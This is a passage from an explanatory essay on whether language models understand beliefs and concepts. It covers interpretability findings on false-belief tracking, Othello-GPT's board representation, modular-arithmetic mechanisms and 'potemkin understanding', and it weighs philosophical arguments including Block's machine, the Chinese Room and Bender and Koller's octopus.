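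The two systems also appear to encode different things. Activity patterns in this brain area represent what another person is aware of, but not whether it is true. The model's divergence heads indicate whether a representation is out of date, and in the code experiments their outputs depended little on what the answer was.

The comparison is suggestive at most, because a brain scanner measures which areas are more active, while patching measures which heads affect the answer. People may also use general machinery for both tasks and have a specialised area that adds something for beliefs, and a model could similarly have parts that matter only for beliefs. Sahin and colleagues did not find any, but they accept that their experiments can't rule them out. According to GGBA's *EPFL researchers uncover language neurons in AI that echo the human brain*, a Swiss team that applied brain-mapping methods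 to language models found what appeared to be theory-of-mind clusters in some of them. Units that respond more to stories about minds could exist alongside the shared heads.

### Does shared machinery count against a theory of mind?

One interpretation of the result is that these models have a theory of mind that relies on general-purpose machinery. Most definitions of theory of mind describe what a system can do and don't require dedicated parts. Human reasoning about beliefs surely uses memory and attention, which also serve many other purposes. The experiments are evidence against the model merely reciting the endings of Sally-Anne stories, since the same heads help it answer questions about Python lists.

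The opposing interpretation is that the model has an ability to handle outdated records and treats a belief as just another record. This is a strong objection to relying on false-belief tests alone. If a model can pass them by treating Alice as it would an outdated photograph, passing is not evidence that it represents her as someone who wants things, draws conclusions and acts. It may represent her that way, but researchers would need other tests to show it.

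None of these studies has fully explained how the model works out that Alice missed the move, which it must do before the divergence heads can signal that her information is out of date. This step requires knowledge that people can't see what happens behind them, while the photograph story requires knowledge about cameras and the program requires knowledge of what `copy` does. If a model has anything specific to minds, this earlier stage is a likely place for it, but Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the final position. GPT-4 also seemed to go wrong at this stage in Pi and colleagues' transparent-container stories, since it did much better once the text stated what Anna had recognised.

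Beliefs also differ from photographs in ways that would make better tests. Alice can hear about the move from a friend, be misled later by someone else, or have a false belief about what Bob believes. Sahin and colleagues did not test repeated updates or beliefs about beliefs. Steele and colleagues have two preliminary findings on beliefs about beliefs, each from a single model. In one, a belief about a belief used the same slot for the colour as a simple belief. In the other, from a model with 14 billion parameters, the nested belief had a separate switch. Prakash and colleagues wrote stories with only two characters, so their results don't show how a model would keep track of many people who each know something different.

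## Whether these findings show understanding

Two people could accept every experiment described so far and still disagree about whether any language model understands what a belief is. Claims that a model understands something usually rest on one of two arguments. The argument from behaviour starts with what the model can do:

1. Correctly predicting what characters in false-belief stories will do requires an understanding of beliefs.
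2. The model predicts this correctly.
3. Therefore, the model understands beliefs.

The argument from inside starts with the model's activations:

1. The model has an internal state that tracks X, such as whether the subject is plural or whether Alice's information is out of date.
2. The model uses this state to produce its answers.
3. Understanding X consists in using such a state in this way.
4. Therefore, the model understands X.

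Both arguments are valid, meaning that anyone who accepts an argument's premises has to accept its conclusion. Experiments can test whether a model does the task, has the internal state and uses that state. They can't settle the philosophical question of what understanding is.

Both arguments use "understanding" to mean what a system can work out, explain and apply. Neither is about consciousness, or whether the system experiences anything. Even in people, the two don't always occur together. Someone can feel sure that they understand a proof they have misread, and most people follow most sentences without any particular feeling of understanding.

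### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation without working anything out. Its builders have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass every false-belief test, including Ullman's changed stories, because the builders chose all the replies in advance. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note that sceptics in effect treat language models as real-world approximations of this machine.

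If a machine that answers only from stored texts is possible even in principle, correct answers don't strictly require understanding, and the first premise of the argument from behaviour is false as it stands. But nobody could build the machine. With Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each token, the builders would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ texts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A defender can therefore weaken the premise and claim only that any system small enough to exist needs some method for answering questions it has no stored answer to. This weaker premise is much more plausible, but having such a method falls far short of understanding.

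Real models memorise parts of their training text word for word, so they can still answer some questions from memory. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested how far recall could explain the success of Othello-GPT, the board-game model mentioned earlier, in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained it only on lists of moves, such as "E3" or "C5", from 20 million games of random legal play. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

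The team then trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table can't explain this result, because the table would have no entries for those games.

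Recall alone can't explain what the strongest models of 2026 do either. In October, OpenAI released 372 new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions. No training text contained a proof, because nobody had one. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, as writing that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A month later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic models. Aaronson titled his post on that proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mocking a well-known label for language models.

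These proofs are strong evidence against recall as a general account of language models, but they provide no specific evidence about minds. A model can excel at finding the steps of a proof and still handle Alice's belief the same way it handles an outdated photograph. The proofs also show that an argument can be correct without being understood by whatever checks it. The formal version of the Riemann proof has 17.4 million lines. A program called Lean can check them one step at a time, but nobody thinks Lean understands prime numbers. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

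### From memorised answers to a method

A model can produce the same answers by recalling them or by using a general method, as in an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. Nanda's team trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13.

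The network first memorised its training sums but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Tests on the training sums alone would not have shown this change.

By the end, the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. In simplified form, the score of each candidate answer c is a sum of cosines at several frequencies k:

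score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. A wrong answer can score well at one frequency but not at all of them. The network used five frequencies, but three are enough to show how this works:

| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 40 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
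| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

At several points in training, the team disabled either this mechanism or everything else in the network. The general mechanism had formed before the network did well on new sums, but accuracy on them peaked only after a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore contain both memorised answers and a general method, and its answers to familiar questions won't show which one it is using.

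### Correct definitions, wrong applications

School exams rely on much the same assumption as the argument from behaviour, that a few correct answers show understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this usually works for people because they tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely misunderstanding.

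In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels each possible example or definition x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S for which:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question in the set S correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

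Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. That condition is stricter than necessary, since a test could also work if its questions caught the mistakes that models make, as true-belief controls do. OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect score on one set of false-belief stories but failed most of the true-belief versions, so its score on the false-belief stories alone did not show that it understood the characters' beliefs.

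To find out how common the problem is, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. These are the shares of wrong answers for some of the models:

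| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice as high (0.55 overall), because the team scaled them so that guessing would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples that the models themselves had written. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o (the paper's scores are double these rates). The researchers take these contradictions as a sign that the models' concepts are incoherent. Incoherence explains GPT-4o's errors better than DeepSeek-R1's, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

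One objection is that stating a definition is too easy a test even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. The team therefore simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

A more serious objection is that people might fail the tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people would go wrong. Some of the tasks also seem difficult. For example, the team relied on experts to judge whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. The study is therefore good evidence that these models, all out of date by late 2026, could define a concept without reliably applying it, but weaker evidence that people are very different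 in this respect.

### What a thermostat lacks

A simple thermostat satisfies the first two premises of the argument from inside. Its metal strip bends as the room warms, so the strip's shape tracks the temperature, and when the strip bends far enough, it switches off the heating. Few people would conclude that the thermostat understands temperature, so understanding must require more than using a state that tracks something.

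The thermostat also meets Harding's three conditions for representation. Its strip carries information about the room's temperature, affects the heating in a useful way, and can be wrong, as when someone puts a candle under it. These may be good conditions for representation, but they are too weak to show understanding.

The plural unit in the English LSTM does more than the strip, because it keeps the subject's number until the verb. But its only known effect is to make some verb forms more likely than others. Nothing in the experiments connects it to counting, or to the fact that two boys can be in different places. It would be odd to conclude from this evidence that the network understands what it means for there to be more than one of something.

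Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. On this view, a thermostat lacks understanding because its one state isn't connected to any others. A better candidate would have many interdependent states and use them together to deal with new cases.

### A board that researchers can read and alter

Othello-GPT has such a set of states. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can change many squares, a model can't determine who holds a square just from who played there.

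Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler representation. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Suppose +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours", and +1 also means that it is black's turn and −1 that it is white's. Then the colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is a product:

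colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can add two numbers but not multiply them. When the team looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares instead, linear probes identified the state of the board almost perfectly.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations x in small steps until the probe reported a different disc on one square:

new x = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the altered board)

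They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used information from the original board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Nanda's team got the same kind of result by erasing discs. These results are strong evidence for the first two premises of the argument from inside. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, so the evidence isn't limited to one network.

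It is less clear whether Othello-GPT learned the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Lin and colleagues (2024) described what the model had learned as "a bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that B4 changes colour if someone has just played A4 and certain discs are on B4 and C4. A model with enough of these heuristics could handle every square and direction without learning a general rule.

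The difference should matter most in unusual games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises Vafa and colleagues' study of two versions of the model. The version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. It also sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games treated identical boards alike. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues had only about 112,000 championship games for training, and expert players avoid many legal moves.

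The version trained on random games has weaknesses too. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is consistent with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the model's top prediction. Nanda's team had also noticed that the model relies less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simple shortcuts are enough when few squares are empty.

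If Othello-GPT understands anything, it understands which squares hold which discs and, less certainly, what makes a move legal. Training on random games did not require it to learn how to win.

### The Chinese Room and the replaced neurons

Some philosophers would deny that a program understands anything, however rich its internal states are. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, observe that most current arguments against meaning in computers go back to the 1980s and 1990s. The most famous is John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment from 1980, in which an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. The replies are so good that people outside think the person understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language merely by following a program.

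A common reply is that the person and the instructions together might understand Chinese, even though the person alone does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions and still not understand a word. But this may not settle the disagreement, because anyone who thought the whole system understood could say the same about the memorised system.

Kosinski agrees that nobody in Searle's story understands Chinese. He thinks the story describes a single neuron, which also follows fixed rules without understanding anything, and is misleading about a network of them. He argues as follows:

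1. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, although none of its neurons does.
2. Suppose each neuron is swapped for a tiny Chinese Room whose operator follows instructions and produces exactly the same signals. The resulting replica would still understand Chinese.
3. Someone could build up to this replica from a single room by adding more rooms. At some stage the rooms would form a network like a language model, trained to predict Chinese text.
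4. The single room does not understand and the replica does, so understanding must begin somewhere in between.

The argument is weakest in its next step, from "somewhere in between" to language models. Even if the replica understands Chinese, understanding might begin long before the network can predict text or long after. Kosinski recognises this and leaves the question to the reader.

Someone could also construct a series that starts with one room and passes through a pocket calculator on the way to the replica, but this wouldn't show that calculators might understand Chinese. Whether a language model understands depends on whether it shares the features of the brain that produce understanding, and the argument doesn't identify those features. Searle would also reject the second step, because he thought that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers and that simulating its signals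 doesn't reproduce those powers.

For those who accept its second step, the replacement argument establishes that a system can understand something even if none of its parts does. This counts against dismissing language models just because they only multiply and add numbers. Kosinski also credits the replica with consciousness, but the argument does not show that understanding and consciousness would begin at the same point in the series.

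### Can text alone provide meaning?

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020, about the data rather than the machine:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language that a speaker uses it to communicate.
2. Text contains only the form.
3. A system can't learn this relation from only one side of it.
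4. Therefore, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two stranded English speakers until it learns the patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to.

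As a prediction about behaviour, the story now looks wrong, since chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. But people have written a lot about bears, and Bender and Koller could reply that a model's advice has meaning only for the person who reads it. The argument therefore depends mainly on its first premise.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected that premise in 2022, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Beckmann and Queloz place this idea in a long philosophical tradition. On this view, understanding the concept "bachelor" requires understanding its links to "man" and "unmarried". The idea also explains how a word like "unicorn" can have a meaning even though unicorns don't exist.

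Knowing how concepts relate to each other may not be enough to understand every word. A system could learn from text that red is the colour of blood, that it is closer to orange than to green and that it often means "stop", and still be unable to pick out a red cup. People who think understanding "red" includes this ability will conclude that the system only partly understands the word. "Belief" supports Piantadosi and Hill's view better, because nobody can point at a belief. Much of what people know about beliefs is how they relate to perception, desire and action, and stories describe many such relations.

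Othello-GPT also bears on the third premise. Beckmann and Queloz repeat an analogy by Kenneth Li, who led the work on the model. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch laid out like the board and rearranges them, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Like the octopus, the crow has had access only to form, but it has worked out the situation that the form describes.

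The analogy is weaker for ordinary language. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, which a short program can compute, but no text determines the state of the world so completely. The experiment shows that form can be enough when it contains all the relevant information. It leaves open how much of the world a model can recover from text on the internet.

Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems that learn from text alone. They accepted that other kinds of data could help connect words with the world. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the most powerful models now also process images, audio or video. The argument still applies to the base versions of models such as OLMo 2, which learned from text alone.

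It is also separate from the earlier objection that models "only" predict the next token. Angius and colleagues quote the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to that objection, which is that natural selection only favours fitness but has produced animals that can see and fly.

### Degrees of understanding

Both arguments treat understanding as something that a model either has or lacks. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who later co-wrote the paper on emergence discussed earlier, proposed in 2023 that researchers should instead study different modes of understanding, with different strengths and limits. Beckmann and Queloz have since worked out a graded account, with three levels that each correspond to something researchers can look for inside a model:

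- **Conceptual understanding.** The model has a feature that connects many different descriptions of the same thing, and it uses that feature.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model connects its features into facts and, in the more demanding version, updates them as the situation changes.
- **Principled understanding.** The model has a compact mechanism that captures the rule behind many facts, so it no longer has to store them separately.

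Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature affects what the model writes, and the absurd answer suggests that there are right and wrong ways to apply it. A thermostat's strip also reacts to many sources of heat, but they all reach it as the same physical quantity, whereas an English description and a photograph of the bridge share no such surface property.

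Othello-GPT is their example of a model that keeps track of a changing situation, and the network that adds angles is their example of principled understanding. By the same criteria, the findings on sentiment, number and belief come out roughly like this:

| Finding | Concept | Changing situation | General principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | good evidence | a running estimate of the tone of the text | no evidence |
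| Grammatical number | good evidence for a grammatical feature | tracks the sentence, not the world | partial, because it fails in nested clauses |
| Belief tracking | good evidence for a signal that information is outdated | good evidence in short stories | not shown for minds |

Sentiment fits the conceptual level best, because the sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia connect many ways of praising and criticising something and affect the models' judgments. However, each model may have several related concepts of sentiment instead of one.

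Number agreement is harder to place among the levels because they were designed for knowledge of the world, and agreement is a fact about sentences. The LSTM's mechanism works for many nouns and verbs, so it is more general than a list of memorised phrases, but it captures only part of the rule. The LSTM also has units that track the number of the nearest noun. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures, so they ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task instead of which level the whole model has reached.

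Belief tracking is a good example of following a changing situation. The mechanism has some generality, since largely the same attention heads work for photographs and copied lists, but it handles outdated information in general rather than minds in particular. Principled understanding of minds would require a mechanism that connects what characters see, believe and want with what they do, and that works equally well whether the story is about films or fruit. Nobody has found such a mechanism in these models, and GPT-4o's inconsistent answers to the two puzzles are evidence that it did not have one.
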